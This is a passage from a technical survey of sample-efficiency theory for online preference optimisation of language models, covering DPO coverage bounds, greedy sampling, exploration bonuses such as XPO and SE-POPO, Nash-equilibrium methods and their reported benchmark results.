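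Equal batches use more pairs than necessary. The number of pairs needed to shrink the error by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large when r is large, because coverage is poor, and when r is tiny, because high precision requires more data. If C(r) = e^{2r} and A = 1, halving the error takes about 180 pairs at r = 3, 30 at r = 1 and 490 at r = 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more labels early and late in training, and fewer in between.

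### How many labels this saves

Offline DPO needs about C/ε² comparisons to bring the weights within ε of θ*, while the online version needs about C·ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these come to 10,000C and 4.6C.

The comparison overstates the advantage of online training because it omits a term. The full online count is the larger of C·ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², since labels are noisy and high precision takes many pairs even with perfect coverage. In the two-response example, bringing the log-odds within 0.01 would take about 9 million pairs from a nearly optimal policy and 2.25 billion from the reference. The saving is a factor of 250, which equals C, rather than the 2,000 implied by the simple comparison. If the reference policy already covered the target well, online training would save little.

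Could a better offline method avoid this cost? Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that learns from n pairs sampled from the reference policy. They consider a single prompt with d responses, where the optimal policy is close to uniform but the reference policy makes some responses exponentially rare. For any estimator π̂ there is an optimal policy of this kind with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \min\!\Big(\frac{C}{n},\, \frac{1}{d^2}\Big)$$

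Earlier lower bounds, including one by Xie and colleagues, showed that any learner starting from a poor reference policy, online or offline, needs roughly C samples before it can learn anything useful. The new bound shows that for an offline learner, the factor C also multiplies the number of samples needed to reach each further level of precision, whereas for an online learner it mostly matters at the start. This is a worst-case result, with a reference policy chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, so it doesn't show that ordinary datasets are this bad.

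When a reward model supplies the annotations, the learner can also avoid label noise by fitting the difference between two scores directly, instead of turning them into a random win or loss. Kim and colleagues show that the error then falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error.

### Two rounds with a design computed in advance

The same analysis led them to a method that removes C from the count altogether. It uses G-optimal design, a technique from experimental statistics for choosing measurements so that the least certain prediction is as certain as possible. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 shows that, with d features, a good choice of measurements keeps the worst prediction variance proportional to d, however many options there are. The algorithm has four steps:

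1. For each prompt, compute the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response, relative to the average response.
2. Choose how often to use each prompt by the same criterion.
3. Collect n pairs, half from the reference policy and half from this design, and minimise the DPO loss.
4. Collect another n pairs, with the newly fitted policy in place of the reference, and minimise the loss again.

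About dR²/ε² pairs per round are then enough. This error weights mistakes by how much they matter under the optimal policy, so it is not quite the distance used above. In the two-response example, the design would give each response half the time, and the first batch of 20,000 would contain about 5,000 informative pairs instead of 40.

However, this gain comes from deliberate exploration, not from sampling the current policy. The learner draws half its data from a distribution that it computes in advance to be informative. That computation covers every prompt and every possible response, which is feasible for a small list of options but not for all the texts a language model could write. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the method can avoid solving a separate problem for each prompt.

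### Why greedy sampling works under a KL penalty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but its argument relies on the penalty instead of on changing coverage. In this literature, "greedy" means acting on the current best estimate without adding a bonus for uncertainty, though the policy itself remains random.

Greedy learning can fail completely without a KL penalty. The learner always picks the response with the highest estimated score, so a few unlucky early labels can make it drop the best response and never try it again. A KL penalty prevents this. Every candidate policy has the form given earlier for the optimal policy, which multiplies a response's reference probability by e^{ηf}/Z, where f is the response's estimated score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the factor e^{ηf} lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z,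 which is the average of that factor under the reference policy. Their ratio therefore lies between e^{−η} and e^η, so no candidate can make a response more than e^η times rarer or more common than it is under the reference policy. The learner therefore keeps sampling every response that the reference policy would give, however wrong its current estimate is.

The algorithm is short:

1. Start with π_1 = π_ref.
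2. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and obtain a label.
3. Fit a reward model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Take the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for that reward model as the next policy, and return to step 2.

For general preferences, the learner fits win probabilities directly and uses the equilibrium policy in step 4. In both cases the second response always comes from the reference policy, so the loop is not fully on-policy, unlike the one Kim and colleagues analyse. The proof relies on this use of the reference policy because it bounds every error by an error on pairs drawn from that policy.

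The regret after T rounds is at most of order

$$e^{\eta}\, d_E \,\log(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate models. The eluder dimension d_E measures, roughly, how often a new comparison can separate candidates that agreed on all the earlier ones. Theorists usually expect regret to grow as √T, and Wu and colleagues report the first logarithmic bound for general preferences.

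The improvement arises because, near the objective's maximum, a small error in the scores lowers the penalised value only in proportion to the square of the error. With two responses, a uniform reference, β = 1 and a true score gap of 1, a learner that estimates a gap of 1.2 loses 0.0037 in value, while one that estimates 1.1 loses 0.00095, about a quarter as much. Errors in the scores typically shrink as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds these errors add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10.

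The same squaring helps offline. Wu and colleagues also prove that one greedy fit to a fixed dataset comes within v of the best value with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/v, and logarithmic regret corresponds to the same rate online. Their results therefore show that greedy estimation is good enough, but not that online data are better. Kim and colleagues' offline comparison count has the same form, because their ε is a distance between weights and the loss in value is at most proportional to ε². In their analysis, online sampling stops C from multiplying the part of the count that grows as ε shrinks. The factor e^η always remains in Wu and colleagues' bound, and they leave open whether it is necessary.

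They also compared greedy sampling with optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertain responses, in a simulation with six responses and η = 1. Regret grew at about the same rate under both, though it ended slightly higher for greedy sampling. This is an easy case for greedy sampling, since no candidate policy can differ from the reference by more than a factor of 2.7. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the explicit dependence on the eluder dimension. It also shows that greedy sampling has the stronger guarantee when the KL penalty is strong enough, while added exploration gives the sharper bound as the penalty weakens.

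### When only the top response counts

Logarithmic regret still grows without limit. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that this growth understates how fast greedy methods learn, because the usual regret counts every small error in the policy's probabilities. If a developer uses the reward model only to pick one response, the model only has to rank the right one first. Kang's temperature-zero regret is the true score lost by always choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest.

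Ordinary regret and temperature-zero regret can differ a lot. Suppose two responses have true scores of 1 and 0, but the learner estimates them as 0.4 and 0. With a uniform reference and β = 1, its policy gives the better response 60% of the time instead of the optimal 73%, so ordinary regret keeps accumulating. Temperature-zero regret is already zero because the learner ranks the two responses correctly.

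Kang keeps the greedy procedure but draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose the best response to every prompt leads all others by at least a fixed gap. A reward model that ranks the wrong response first must then differ from the truth by a minimum amount. The KL penalty ensures that this difference shows up in the sampled pairs, for the same reason as in Wu and colleagues' proof, so the model fits the preferences measurably worse. The chance that such a model still fits best therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If that chance were e^{−0.05t} after t comparisons, the expected number of mistakes would total about 20, however long training continued. Cumulative temperature-zero regret is therefore bounded. The corresponding result for offline data from the reference policy is that about log(1/ε) comparisons bring the expected regret below ε.

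The gap assumption is much stronger than it first appears, because it applies to every reward function the learner might fit, as well as to the true one. Two reward functions that differ by less than half the gap on every response must rank the same response first. If the weights of a neural reward model change gradually, in steps small enough to stay within that limit, the top response never changes. A family of reward functions connected by such gradual changes can therefore satisfy the assumption only if all its members already agree on the best response to nearly every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem can apply to a finite list of distinct candidates, but not usefully to a network with continuously adjustable weights.

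Even the gap in the true scores is doubtful for text, because rewording one sentence may produce an almost equally good answer. Kang reasonably defends the assumption by arguing that users may be unable to notice very small differences, but the theorem still requires one answer to score clearly higher than all others.

Kang's simulation shows that the behaviour can occur when the assumption fails for the fitted class. With six responses and 200 rounds, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100. But Kang searched for a problem with a clear gap and used the 47th candidate, in which the best response led by at least 0.27 for every prompt.

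### Samplers that speed up training

These results concern how many comparisons the learner needs, and they assume that it can find the best fit to them. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how many gradient steps the fitting takes. They give every response its own adjustable parameter and assume exact gradients, as if the learner had unlimited labels. They measure error as the largest difference between a true score gap and the gap implied by the policy.

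If training samples pairs uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Optimisation researchers call this geometric decrease linear convergence. Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than geometrically.

Their improved sampler corrects an imbalance in the DPO gradient. For two responses with an implied score gap of z, a small error in the gap changes the predicted win probability by σ′(z) times that error. The slope σ′ is largest at z = 0, so training corrects close comparisons faster than lopsided ones, and no single learning rate suits both. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(z) removes the imbalance, and

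$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

shows how to do it. The constant corresponds to uniform pairs. The exponential terms correspond to pairs in which one response is more likely to have a high implied score and the other a low one. Mixing both kinds of pair in the right proportion lets one step cancel the main part of every error, leaving only a remainder proportional to its square. This is quadratic convergence, with a bound of 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps that is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

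Shi and colleagues group ordinary on-policy DPO with the uniform sampler, replacing the uniform distribution with the current policy. They therefore agree with Kim and colleagues that the simple loop can converge geometrically, but their theory also implies that a better sampler would converge faster. It is unclear how large this advantage is in practice, because labels are usually scarcer than gradient steps. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers reach an error proportional to the noise, but Shi and colleagues have no lower bound showing that uniform sampling does worse.

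Their language-model experiments suggest that the new sampler helps modestly. After three rounds on a safety dataset, it had a win rate of 80.7% against the initial model, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset the win rates were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, and the difference between the first two was within the variation across runs. Most of the gain over ordinary DPO came from on-policy sampling itself. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

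*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines which responses are worth sampling. It shows that a gradient step raises a response's implied score if the response wins against the sampled alternatives more often than the policy predicts. The change is larger for responses that appear more often, and a response that never appears gets no direct update.

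They then analyse a simplified model in which each response is a number, the best response is a linear function of the prompt, and the policy adds normally distributed noise to its own guess. Online DPO converges to the best response if the data cover all possible responses and each new policy becomes the next reference. After t rounds, the remaining error in the guess is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\,s^2}$$

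times the original, where s² is the initial variance of the noise. With β = s² = 1, it falls to a third after one round and to 5% after ten. The variance shrinks by the same factor, so the policy eventually gives only one response. That is the intended outcome in this model, but the formula is exactly what a single round with penalty β/t would give. Repeatedly replacing the reference gradually removes the KL penalty, and for that reason the other Kim group advises against it when the goal is the original optimal policy.

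Kim, Bai and colleagues also study best-of-K sampling, in which the policy writes K responses and a reward model picks the best one for the pair. When the policy is far from the target, this increases the curvature of the loss and raises the upper limit on gradient size, both of which tend to speed up training. When the policy is close to the target, the curvature is lower than with ordinary sampling, so the technique should help most in early rounds.

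### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that an annotator's labels follow the true preferences, and that the learner's model class contains the right answer, which theorists call realisability. The remaining assumptions differ:

| Result | Preferences | Model | Optimisation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | Bradley–Terry | Linear softmax; all features vary under the optimal policy | Exact minimum each round | Each batch above a threshold proportional to C |
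| Kim and colleagues, two-round design | Bradley–Terry | Linear softmax | Exact minimum, plus the design | About dR²/ε² pairs per round |
| Wu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry or general | Finite set of candidates | Exact fit and exact optimal policy | One response from the reference policy |
| Kang | Bradley–Terry | Every candidate has a clear best response | Exact fit and exact optimal policy | Both responses from the current policy |
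| Shi and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | One parameter per response | Exact gradients, or small noise | Samplers that can reach every response |
| Kim, Bai and colleagues, convergence | Bradley–Terry | Linear with normal noise | Exact minimum each round | All responses possible; reference updated |

Exact optimisation is a convenient simplifying assumption for linear models, where the DPO loss has a single minimum. Nobody can guarantee that training a large neural network will minimise the loss exactly, and developers usually stop after one or a few passes over each batch.

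If an annotator's labels follow consistent but mistaken preferences, the loop converges to the annotator's preferred policy, and better coverage only speeds up that convergence. This matters for AI feedback because AI annotators, such as the one Guo and colleagues used, do not always agree with human raters. Their choices also may not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

The batch threshold is the part most relevant to the case against deliberate exploration. Its constants are so large that, with 100 features and βR = 1, the formula requires a batch at least 28 million times C. The theorem therefore explains why the error falls quickly, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. The dependence on C is harder to dismiss. In the two-response example, the loop worked because 40 of the first 20,000 pairs happened to be informative. If the better response were as rare as the one-in-a-million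 response described earlier, the first batch would probably miss it, and Kim and colleagues accept that a learner sampling from such a reference cannot avoid this initial difficulty.

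## The view that the learner must explore deliberately

Xie and colleagues formalised this initial difficulty as a theorem. Their example has one prompt and two responses. Response *a* scores 1 and response *b* scores ½, so *a* wins 62% of comparisons between them. The reference policy gives *a* with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)) and *b* otherwise. At β = 0.01, ε is about four in a million. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of *a* by e⁵⁰ and gives it almost every time.

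Online DPO starts from the reference policy and samples two responses per round, and almost always both are b. When both are b, their terms in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy and its gradient is zero. The policy therefore stays the same, and the next round is just as unlikely to produce a. There is a 37% chance that a does not appear in the first 134,000 rounds. Until it does, the learner's value stays at 0.5, while the optimum is 0.875.

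For any β below about 0.087, there is some reference policy with which online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least ⅛ short of the optimum for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. Iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way. The result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' theorem because that theorem applies only once a batch is large enough to contain informative pairs. The protection that the KL penalty gives greedy sampling does not help here, because the better response is already too rare under the reference policy.

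The proof gives the learner only two candidate policies, the reference and the optimum. Both fit the uninformative data equally well, and the proof breaks the tie in favour of the reference. A learner that chose the optimum instead would sample *a* in the next round. The proof's tie-break has some basis in practice, because gradient descent also leaves the policy unchanged when the gradient is zero. Online DPO lacks a rule for choosing between policies that fit the data equally well.

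Xie and colleagues focus on small β because a strong penalty would keep the model close to its existing behaviour. Checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one, so feedback could in principle teach a model to write proofs and programs that its annotators could not, but the model has to produce one before anyone can approve it.

### Optimism in one extra term

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), changes online DPO in two places:

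1. Start with π_1 = π_ref and an empty dataset.
2. Draw a prompt x_t, one response y_t from the current policy and one response ỹ_t from the reference policy.
3. Obtain a label and add the pair to the dataset.
4. Choose the next policy by minimising the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus a bonus term:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\,\text{pair } i)\Big\}$$

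5. After T rounds, keep the policy with the highest value on validation data.

The number α ≥ 0 sets the strength of the bonus. At first sight the bonus looks perverse, since it lowers the probability of responses that the reference model gives and does not specify what should replace them. The formula for the optimal policy explains it. If π is the optimal policy for some score function f, then

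$$-\beta\log\pi(\tilde y|x) \;=\; \beta\log Z_f(x) \;-\; f(x,\tilde y) \;-\; \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y|x)$$

The derivation of DPO showed that β log Z_f is the highest value any policy could reach if f were the true score. The last term does not depend on π. Lowering log π(ỹ) therefore favours score functions under which the best policy would score much higher than the reference model's responses. Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of a score, so the reference responses serve as the zero point.

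This is a form of optimism, an old principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts on the most favourable view consistent with its data, so it either earns a high score or learns from the next labels that the view was wrong.

In the two-response example, the first round compares b with b, so both candidates have the same DPO loss. The log-probability of b is almost zero under the reference policy and −37.5 under the optimal one, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. In the second round, XPO samples a and compares it with a b from the reference policy. If a had been the worse response, with a score of 0, each round would add, on average, 0.09 more to the optimistic candidate's DPO loss than to the reference's, while the bonus would be 37.5α. With α below about 0.0025, the extra loss would outweigh the bonus.

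The example also shows why the second response comes from the reference policy. Two draws from the optimistic candidate would both be a, so no label would ever compare a with b. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses.

### What the XPO guarantee needs

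Suppose scores lie between 0 and R, and V is the largest value of |β log(π/π_ref)| for any candidate policy and response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the candidates include the optimal policy and α is tuned suitably, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

The reference policy's coverage does not appear. In its place is coverability, which for a single prompt is

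$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} \;=\; \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\;\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

C_cov is the coverage that the best data-collecting policy μ would achieve, even if that policy is unknown. In the two-response example, a μ that gives each response half the time keeps the ratio to at most 2, whereas the largest ratio to the reference policy is about 268,000. For a target error v, the number of comparisons grows as C_cov/v², with no explicit factor of e^(1/β).

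Coverability can itself be enormous. If the candidates include a separate policy concentrated on each of N responses, C_cov is N, because the learner may have to try every response. For a class that could concentrate on any ten-token text, C_cov is 10⁴⁷, the same figure that global coverage required for offline DPO. The theorem is useful when the candidates generalise, so that labels on a few responses rule out most of the other candidates. It replaces a requirement on the starting model with a requirement on how varied the candidates are. The theorem also assumes exact minimisation in step 4, although the bonus makes that problem non-convex.

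Two other groups published similar bonuses in the same week of May 2024. *Self-Exploring Language Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, has no guarantee on the number of samples needed, according to Xie and colleagues. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, by Cen and colleagues, has one for linear models, but the bound still grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Both groups reported better results from exploration. At about the same time, another team reversed the sign of such a bonus to make offline training pessimistic.

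*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to training with a limit on the expected amount of unwanted behaviour, such as harmful output. The exploratory variants of its method also have guarantees that do not depend on the coverage of existing data.

### When one response nearly always wins

The factor e^(2R) in the XPO bound is harmless if scores span one or two points, but not for questions with a single correct answer, where one response wins almost every comparison and the gap in scores is therefore very large. Xie and colleagues describe the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and point out that every earlier guarantee contains it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can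 avoid it.

The trouble comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a response scores 10 or 11. How hard this is depends on the response it uses for comparison:

| Score of the comparison response | Win rate if the score is 10 | Win rate if the score is 11 | Labels needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.998% | 220,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 73% | 20 |

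XPO always compares the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's. As the trained policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison and so learns almost nothing about how to improve further.

The method of Chen, Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, gradually raises the standard of comparison:

1. Let the comparison sampler π_sam be the reference policy.
2. For T rounds, pair a response from the current policy with one from π_sam, obtain a label, and refit the policy with an exploration bonus.
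3. Make a random mixture of the policies from those rounds the new π_sam, and return to step 2 with a fresh start from the reference policy.
4. Stop after about R such intervals and output the last mixture.

The bonus also changes. Each refit minimises

$$\sum_i \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\,\text{pair } i) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(y,y')\big)\Big]$$

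where h_π is again the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss. The expectation is the win rate against the sampler that the policy's own implied scores predict. XPO's bonus keeps growing as the imagined value of unseen responses grows. This one can never exceed α, so once a response would win nearly every comparison, imagining a still higher score for it gains almost nothing.

Suppose an interval starts with a sampler whose responses score 0, while the best response scores 10 and would win almost every comparison. After enough rounds the learner has a policy that wins nearly as often, say 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 3 points. Distinguishing a lead of 3 from a lead of 10 would take many more comparisons, but the learner doesn't need to, because the next interval starts with a sampler at 3 and the same reasoning applies. Once the learner's responses lead the sampler's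 by no more than one point, a lemma bounds the remaining shortfall in score by 20R times the shortfall in win rate, so the conversion factor is proportional to R instead of exponential in R.

Altogether, the number of comparisons needed to come within v of the best expected score is of order

$$\frac{d\,R^{7}\log|\mathcal R|}{v^{2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate score functions. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of d features, and an appendix relaxes this. It also takes β close to zero and assumes that the best policy is not too far from the reference in KL divergence. R⁷ is hardly small, though at R = 10 it is ten million, while the corresponding factor for XPO, e^(4R), is above 10¹⁷.

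XPO and SE-POPO differ in how they choose the second response in a pair. XPO samples it from a fixed comparison policy, and its proof relies on this because the current policy continues to be compared with a different one. SE-POPO keeps the comparison policy fixed only within each interval, because comparisons with a weak policy eventually stop being informative.

### Opponents instead of scores

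Both algorithms assume that responses have scores. With general preferences the target is instead the unbeaten policy described earlier, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Adding the KL penalty gives each player an incentive to stay near the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

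The first player tries to raise this number and the second to lower it. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy and the value is ½. A policy's distance from equilibrium is measured by how far the best opponent's result against it exceeds ½.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which framed alignment in this way, first trains a preference model that predicts which of two responses will win. It then improves the policy against a blend of the current policy and the reference. Later methods drop the preference model. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, samples pairs from the current policy, labels them, and fits the next policy directly with a squared loss. With unlimited data, the minimiser of that loss is

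$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-s\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{s\beta}\;\exp\!\big(s\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

where s is the step size. Each response gains probability according to how often it beats the current policy, while the middle factor pulls the policy back towards the reference. Optimisation researchers call this kind of update mirror descent. With suitable steps and exact win rates, it converges to the equilibrium.

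However, a learner has to estimate the win rates from its own samples. In June 2026, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* showed that this can fail just as online DPO does. The example has three responses: a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c are evenly matched. The reference policy gives a and c with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each, which is again about four in a million at β = 0.02, and b the rest of the time. The equilibrium policy gives a 79% of the time, c 18% and b only 3%, so the learner has to move nearly all of the probability away from b. But nearly every pair it samples is b against b, and the loss on such a pair is the same for every policy, so the learner's policy doesn't change. At this β, there is at least a 50% chance that the policy is still unchanged after 33,000 pairs. In general, the number of pairs the learner may need grows as e^(1/(4β)).

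This proof, like the one for DPO, breaks ties in favour of the reference policy. It was harder to construct because the candidate set must also contain the mirror-descent updates the learner would make given the true win rates.

### Searching for a revealing opponent

XPO's bonus does not transfer to this setting. It relies on a single value that the learner can be optimistic about, and a game has none, since a response that does well against one opponent may do badly against another. The learner also has to know how its policy would fare against opponents it has never met. Exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), the remedy in the same paper, repeats three steps:

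1. Collect pairs in which one response comes from a recent policy and the other from a separate explorer policy. Estimate how often each stored response beats the current policy by comparing it with fresh samples.
2. Fit the next policy π_t with a squared loss like INPO's, minus α_t times the log-probability of the learner's own latest responses.
3. Choose a new explorer, π̂_t.

The extra term in step 2 has the opposite sign to XPO's. It raises the probability of responses the learner has just given, which keeps π_t close to its predecessor. The term is meant to prevent large updates, which can destabilise learning in a game because the target changes whenever the policy does.

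Exploration happens in step 3. For each rival candidate π, let D_π(y) = log π_t(y) − log π(y) be its disagreement with the new policy about response y. The explorer is the sampler that maximises

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}}[D_\pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\hat\pi}[D_\pi(y')]\Big)^2}{c + \sum_{\text{past batches}}\text{average of }\big(D_\pi(y)-D_\pi(y')\big)^2}$$

where c is a positive constant. The numerator is large when the explorer's responses would bring out a disagreement between the new policy and some rival. The denominator is large when past pairs have already tested that disagreement. In the three-response example, pairs of b against b test nothing, so the denominator stays at c, and the explorer favours samplers that often give a or c.

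ENPO's regret then grows roughly as √T, without the factor e^(1/β). The paper calls the method sample-efficient for this reason, but it still needs a very large number of labels. In round t the algorithm compares each of roughly t² stored responses with t fresh ones, so the total number of labels after T rounds grows as T⁴. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many labels. The paper says that no attempt was made to optimise the batch size.

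A second algorithm, bonus-explorer ENPO (BENPO), achieves logarithmic regret of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal P}\,\log(T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\beta}$$

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference models and d_𝒫 is a variant of the eluder dimension. Wu and colleagues' greedy method also has logarithmic regret, but with a factor of e^η. BENPO removes this factor by choosing, for each prompt, the opposing response about which the surviving preference models disagree most. To do so it has to fit a preference model, solve the whole game in every round and search all possible responses. It exists only as a theoretical algorithm.

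### From the proved algorithms to the trained ones

All three papers report experiments with eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and three large rounds of data collection. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the last round, in per cent:

| Study | Starting model | Passive loop | XPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 9.1 | 27.3 (iterative DPO) | 29.4 | – |
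| Chen, Chen and colleagues | 10.2 | 36.1 (iterative DPO) | 38.2 | 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* | 28.6 | 45.8 (INPO) | 40.8 | 47.9 (DENPO) |

In each study the new method beats the passive loop by two to four points. But nobody trained the algorithms in the theorems, and how much the trained versions differ from them varies a good deal between methods.

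Xie and colleagues tested XPO in a preprint of May 2024. They drew both responses from the current policy, which they warn against in their own analysis, and applied the bonus to the stored pairs. They set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was ordinary iterative DPO. They clipped the log-ratios in the bonus to keep training stable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, XPO reached 27.2% and iterative DPO 24.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 73.5%, XPO 76.0% and DPO 72.9%.

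A simpler search method did about as well. An earlier model from another group, trained on the best and worst of eight sampled responses, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, though it needed four times as many responses. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by three or four points between runs with different random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead over DPO. In the version published in 2025, they describe their focus as purely theoretical and leave these experiments out of the main text.

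SE-POPO stays closer to its theory. Sampling from the policy at every gradient step was too slow, so Chen, Chen and colleagues dropped the part of the bonus that required it. The remaining bonus is α times the average of σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))) over the sampler's responses. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when β is small enough. The simplified bonus lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO's does. Both methods produced longer answers than DPO, at about 2,350 characters or tokens against 2,257 by the benchmark's own count. The researchers suspect that the bonus is responsible, since longer texts have lower log-probabilities.

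The SE-POPO researchers think the most realistic test uses held-out prompts judged by the training reward model, because in practice the same people would supply the labels and judge the product. Win rates on that test were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. SE-POPO's lead over DPO is 0.9 points, and the published table doesn't report variation between runs. Its gains are larger on public benchmarks, which use a different judge and which the researchers say offer little insight.

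Their comparison of samplers is more informative. Using iterative DPO without any bonus, they drew the second response either from the current policy or from the reference. After three rounds, sampling from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model and an average reward of −0.02, while sampling from the reference gave 89.4% and −2.63. (The table prints the two rewards the other way round, but the main results and the discussion support this reading.) A policy trained against the reference learned to beat it reliably and then improved much less, as expected from the flat end of the logistic function. So the sampler that XPO's theorem uses works worse in practice than plain on-policy sampling, at least over three rounds.

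The gap is widest for ENPO. Direct ENPO (DENPO), the version for language models, keeps the stabilising term but replaces the search for an explorer. It trains the explorer to favour responses whose probability rose in the latest update, with a KL penalty of strength b for leaving the previous policy. The optimum of that objective is

$$\hat\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\right)^{1/b}$$

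With b = 1 this is the current policy, and a smaller b exaggerates the last step. The formula doesn't measure which responses past comparisons have left untested. If every pair so far has compared response b with itself, the latest update contains no information about responses a or c, and neither does the explorer. DENPO would therefore get stuck on the example that motivated ENPO.

Its results also point to stability more than exploration. At INPO's default step size, DENPO scored 50.7% on Arena-Hard and INPO scored 50.8%. With steps eight times as large, DENPO rose to 55.1% and INPO fell to 17.7%, below the starting model's 36.4%. These are averages over three runs, and the difference at the large step size is much bigger than the variation between runs. A term that holds each policy near its predecessor would be expected to help in this way, but no comparison tests either of DENPO's two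 changes alone. The annotator was a reward model that scores each response separately, so its preferences contain no cycles, and the experiment does not test the cyclic preferences that Nash methods are designed to handle.

In that study, XPO scored 40.8% on AlpacaEval and INPO scored 45.8%, although XPO has an exploration bonus and INPO has none. The two methods also differ in their losses and in how they select pairs, so this result does not isolate the effect of exploration either. Across the three studies, the best evidence for a bonus is that XPO beat iterative DPO by a modest margin, about two points, in two separate laboratories. We cannot tell from a win rate whether training found responses that the starting model would almost never have produced, which is what the theorems guarantee. The case for deliberate exploration rests mainly on the lower bounds, which apply when good responses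 are very rare under the starting model.

DENPO trains two policies and used about 16 GPU-hours per round, compared with 7 for INPO. To make the comparison fairer, one INPO run continued for six rounds, using close to the total compute of three DENPO rounds. INPO's best checkpoint reached 51.8% on Arena-Hard, not far behind DENPO's 54.0%, but by the sixth round INPO had fallen to 33.8%, below its starting model.

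## The view that the training loop needs controls of its own

INPO's decline in its later rounds shows that a training loop can get worse even with fresh labels in every round. Chen and colleagues study how this can happen when the learner has unlimited labels and minimises its loss exactly in each round, so any problem must come from how each round affects the next.

They analyse IPO because it has an exact solution, which is the RLHF optimum with a win rate against the data-collecting policy μ in place of the score:

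$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\mu)\big), \qquad P(y\succ\mu)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

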